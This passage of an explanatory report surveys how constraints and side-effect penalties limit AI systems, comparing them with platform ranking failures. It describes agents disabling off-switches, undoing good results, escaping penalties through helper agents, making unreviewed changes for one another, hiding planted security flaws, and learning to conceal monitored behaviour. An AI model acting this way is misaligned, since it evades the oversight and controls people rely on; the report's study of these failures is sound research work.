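This also solves the cosine example. With w = 2, the total is 1 at x = 0, 0.87 at π/6 and 1 at π/2, so π/6 has the lowest total, as it does for any weight above 1.73. The weight can stay fixed as long as the objective includes the limit. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism.

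Pandit's team prove that a large enough weight keeps the excess as small as the developer likes. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, for example, a weight of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy, which it may not. The limit also still applies only to the average. The team chose a moderate weight by testing several, so some of the tuning remains.

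In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model had a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. They changed both the cost model and the penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the new penalty helped.

### Meeting the limit by fooling the measure

A more basic problem for constraints is that the cost model may misjudge what is safe. When they used Safe RLHF's cost model to score 1,000 of the Safe RLHF model's answers, it passed only 94 as safe. Their own classifier passed 786, and human experts agreed with 714 of those. Safe RLHF's cost model seemed to react to keywords, and even marked a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". Dai and colleagues had measured 86% accuracy for the final round's cost model on their own data, so some of the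 gap may come from different prompts or a different cut-off.

False alarms make a chatbot too cautious, while missed harms let it do damage and still meet the limit. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF model and their own model on 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request. Their classifier judged 98 of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, compared with 14 of their own model's.

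Optimisation can make undetected harms more common. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate N answers, discard those that fail a safety filter and return the highest-scoring one left. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, and a flawed reward model may rank them first. If 0.2% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system returns such an answer 0.2% of the time when it generates one answer, 18% when it generates 100 and 86% when it generates 1,000. The filter's error rate stays the same, and the system always stays within the measured limit.

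### Which platform failures a limit would have prevented

Facebook, X and Google would have avoided some of their problems with a firm limit, but not the ones caused by measuring the wrong thing.

| Failure | Would a limit have prevented it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts with a billion points stayed on top after halving | Yes, if it barred flagged posts from the top of the feed | Extra engagement could not buy back the place |
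| Facebook cut Sparing Sharing by 80% | Only if the limit was public and binding | Executives could have loosened a private limit just as quietly |
| Facebook's demotions failed in 2021–2022 | No | The software was not applying the penalties properly |
| Publishers reworded clickbait to avoid stock phrases | No | The detector's reading would fall while the headline still misled |
| Publishers rented out sections of reputable sites | Not with a limit on average site quality | A few poor pages barely change the average |
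| X showed hostile posts to sympathetic viewers | Not with a limit on predicted objections | Those viewers seldom object, and the people harmed may never see the post |

A penalty weight that adjusted over time might have revealed the 2021–2022 fault sooner. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the system can't meet its limit. If Facebook had tied the strength of its demotions to the measured spread of misinformation, engineers would have seen the weight climb with little effect on that spread.

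Zuckerberg's 2020 condition on lost interactions was also a constraint, but it protected engagement. Under a limit on harm, Facebook would instead have had to accept whatever loss of engagement was needed to meet the limit.

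## Penalties for an AI system's side effects

To penalise or limit harm, a developer normally has to say in advance what counts as harm. This is difficult when the system is an *agent*, an AI system that acts step by step in an environment. If a robot has to carry a box across a room, its developer can subtract points for breaking the vase in its path, but would also have to anticipate damage to the lamp, the cat and everything else in the room. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes keeping the agent's overall impact on the world low, without listing the things it must not damage.

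Later versions of the idea subtract a penalty at each step:

task reward − λ·d(s, s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the world would otherwise have been in. The *deviation measure*, d, gives the distance between the two, and λ is the weight. Under a penalty, a large enough task reward can justify a change that the task needs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent under a constraint forbidding all irreversible changes could never make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs.

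### Two ways to measure change

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after the longer route either, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box. A penalty for making the starting state unreachable is therefore the same for both routes.

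*Relative reachability* measures how many options the agent has lost:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Another version discounts states that take longer to reach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent could reach all 20 states of a small world from the baseline. It can reach 5 of them after pushing the box into the corner and 15 after pushing it aside, so d is 0.75 for the short route and 0.25 for the long one. The goal is worth 50 points, each move costs 1, and the routes take 5 and 7 moves. If the agent pays the penalty once, its scores are:

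| Weight λ | Short route, relative reachability | Long route, relative reachability | Short route, starting state only | Long route, starting state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 35 | 33 |
| 200 | −105 | −7 | −155 | −157 |

With relative reachability, the long route is best for any weight between 4 and 172. Above 172, the agent does better by standing still and scoring 0. If the penalty uses only the starting state, no weight makes the agent choose the long route.

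Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

d = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could still earn on extra goal i after taking action a. Suppose there are three such goals, worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing. If pushing the box into the corner changes these to 4, 8 and 3, then d = 9/24, or 0.38. If pushing it aside changes them to 9, 9 and 6, then d = 2/24, or 0.08.

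In that last case, the agent was also penalized for making the second goal easier. Turner and colleagues count gains so that the penalty covers an agent disabling its off-switch. Doing so makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalize it.

The extra goals can be unrelated to the task and to what people value. The designers hope that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the goal they should have given it. Five randomly generated goals were enough in the gridworld tests.

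### What the experiments showed

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, each with a different trap, such as a person in the agent's path or an off-switch it could disable. An agent with the AUP penalty avoided all five traps when it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability, in the form they tested, failed in two of the five gridworlds.

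Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which recorded whether the agent had behaved safely. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but a developer who already had such a score would have less need of a general penalty. Without the score, the right weight may be hard to find. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a developer who lowers the weight in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

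The largest early test used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building or removing certain cells and measured the damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. They used AUP with one extra goal, which software generated from random exploration.

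| Task | Damage, compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The AUP penalty reduced damage in every task, usually without lowering reward, but never came close to eliminating the damage. The agents were tested on the same boards they had trained on. A simpler penalty on every changed cell led to less damage than AUP in two tasks, but where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. When the team raised λ well above its usual value, the AUP agent stopped moving.

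*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a variant of AUP to language-model agents, replacing the extra goals with scores from weaker models. The penalty is the difference between these scores for a proposed action and for a cautious fallback. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, much as in the Lagrangian method. In a text adventure game, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for qualities such as honesty and fairness. With a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49, a drop within the variation between runs.

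Their second test showed a larger downside. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. About half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Penalty with a 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Always the most minimal | 0% | 12.0% |

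The penalty met its target but kept only about a fifth of the benefit of thorough work. The method also needs to know after each choice whether a violation occurred, and in the game its fallback was the action with the fewest detected violations. The method can therefore control a harm that someone has already defined, but this gives up much of the original aim of avoiding the need to define harm.

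### Blocking other people and undoing good results

The choice of baseline can create bad behaviour. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. This is *interference*, in which the agent stops a change it did not cause.

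The first reply is to compare the actual world with the one in which the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both, so the agent has no reason to take it. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own good result. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty for this is 1 point a step, an agent that rescues the vase with 15 steps left loses 15 points by leaving it safe. It can avoid most of that penalty by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt, and many of the trained agents did this. The simplest version of relative reachability avoided offsetting, because lifting the vase off the belt removes no options.

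Turner and colleagues address this with a *stepwise baseline*, which compares the world after each action with the world if the agent had skipped only that action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the breakage. The software therefore has to simulate the future after each action and penalize delayed effects in advance.

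*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a remaining gap with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards does not remove the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

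| Baseline | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back on the belt | Leaves the door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | yes | no | no |
| The world if the agent had never acted | no | often | no |
| The world if it had skipped its latest action | no | no | yes |

Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the second baseline for this reason, along with a continuing reward for keeping the task done, which would encourage the agent to leave the vase safe. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent earning such a reward would have a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved, since a good baseline would have to distinguish the purpose of a task from the steps toward it.

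The second and third baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe and well defined. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. An agent that spills coffee over the seats does no extra damage compared with that baseline. A developer could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but would then need a new one for every kind of task.

### Acting through a second agent

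These measures cover only what the agent itself could do, so they may miss what a second agent does. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the 2017 proposal, imagines a robot that earns a reward for pressing a blue button and has a penalty that depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The robot builds a helper from spare parts and programs it to wait two turns and then do as it pleases. Building the helper adds no penalty because it doesn't change the robot's own route to the red button. The robot then does nothing for ever, which always has a penalty of zero under the stepwise baseline, whatever the helper does.

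One reply is to simulate what would happen after the helper is built if the robot did nothing. This catches the simple trick because the robot really does nothing, so the helper can't behave well only in the simulation. But Armstrong argues that the method then amounts to the baseline in which the robot never acts, and that a helper can still weaken this baseline. The robot's penalty rises if the helper presses the red button, but not if the helper just stands beside it, as long as the helper doesn't take the robot's orders. The penalty was meant to stop the robot from gaining the power to do something, but now it only discourages using that power.

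Armstrong thinks this mostly defeats AUP, which tries to limit an agent's power, but not relative reachability, which protects the agent's options. For example, a robot that gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper can no longer walk, and relative reachability would still penalize that loss.

Another reply is to penalise increases in the agent's ability to earn its own task reward. A helper that earns the reward for the agent raises that ability, so the agent can't benefit from the helper without incurring the penalty. But this doesn't penalise damage that has no bearing on the task, such as a broken vase. A third approach sets rules for the helpers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires any agent that the system creates to also obey shutdown commands. The developer must then define what counts as a created agent, and Armstrong asks whether a boulder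 that the robot sets rolling would count.

Nobody appears to have shown a trained agent building a helper to escape such a penalty, but agents do sometimes help each other get around a control. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports tests of four language models. On one benchmark, agents made unreviewed changes for one another in 58.8% of runs when the reviewer was unavailable, although they did so to be helpful rather than to avoid a penalty.

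### How closely this resembles gaming by producers

Producers on real platforms raise engagement, lower measured harm or change identity, although the evidence of how often they do so is uneven. The evidence for interference and offsetting comes from gridworlds that researchers built to provoke them, and the argument about helpers comes from worked examples. No one seems to have reported any of the three in a deployed AI system.

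An agent can offset a side-effect penalty with task reward, just as a producer can offset a ranking penalty with more engagement. Relative reachability can't exceed 1, so with a penalty weight of λ, an agent that destroys every option it had loses at most λ per step, and a large enough task reward will outweigh that loss. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids this by bounding the task reward and giving low impact priority over it. Almost every task changes something, so strict priority could leave the agent with little to do unless the rule allows small changes.

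An AI system can also reduce measured harm without reducing the harm itself, as a publisher does by rewording a misleading headline. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a system running a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of the plant's waste, so it chooses a process that produces less waste, most of it toxic. Training a model with penalties for behaviour that a monitor flags can make that behaviour harder to detect, because the model may learn to conceal it instead of dropping it.

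Offsetting is only loosely similar. When the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the world does move closer to the baseline, so the measure is accurate. The fault is in the baseline, in which the vase is broken.

A clean account has no obvious counterpart when developers train a chatbot on single answers, but a robot's helper is a fairly close match, because the penalty again applies to one actor while the activity moves to another. However, a producer who opens a new account to escape Facebook's strikes still controls it, while Armstrong's robot often has to give up control of its helper for the trick to work. A lender that publishes through a newspaper's website is in a similar position to the robot, since it doesn't control the site it depends on.

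Interference doesn't match any of the producers' three methods, but it most closely resembles the problem Guy Rosen raised about Facebook's "hate bait" detector, which could have penalised publishers for their followers' comments. A publisher penalised this way would have a reason to silence its followers, much as the agent has a reason to take the customer's sushi.
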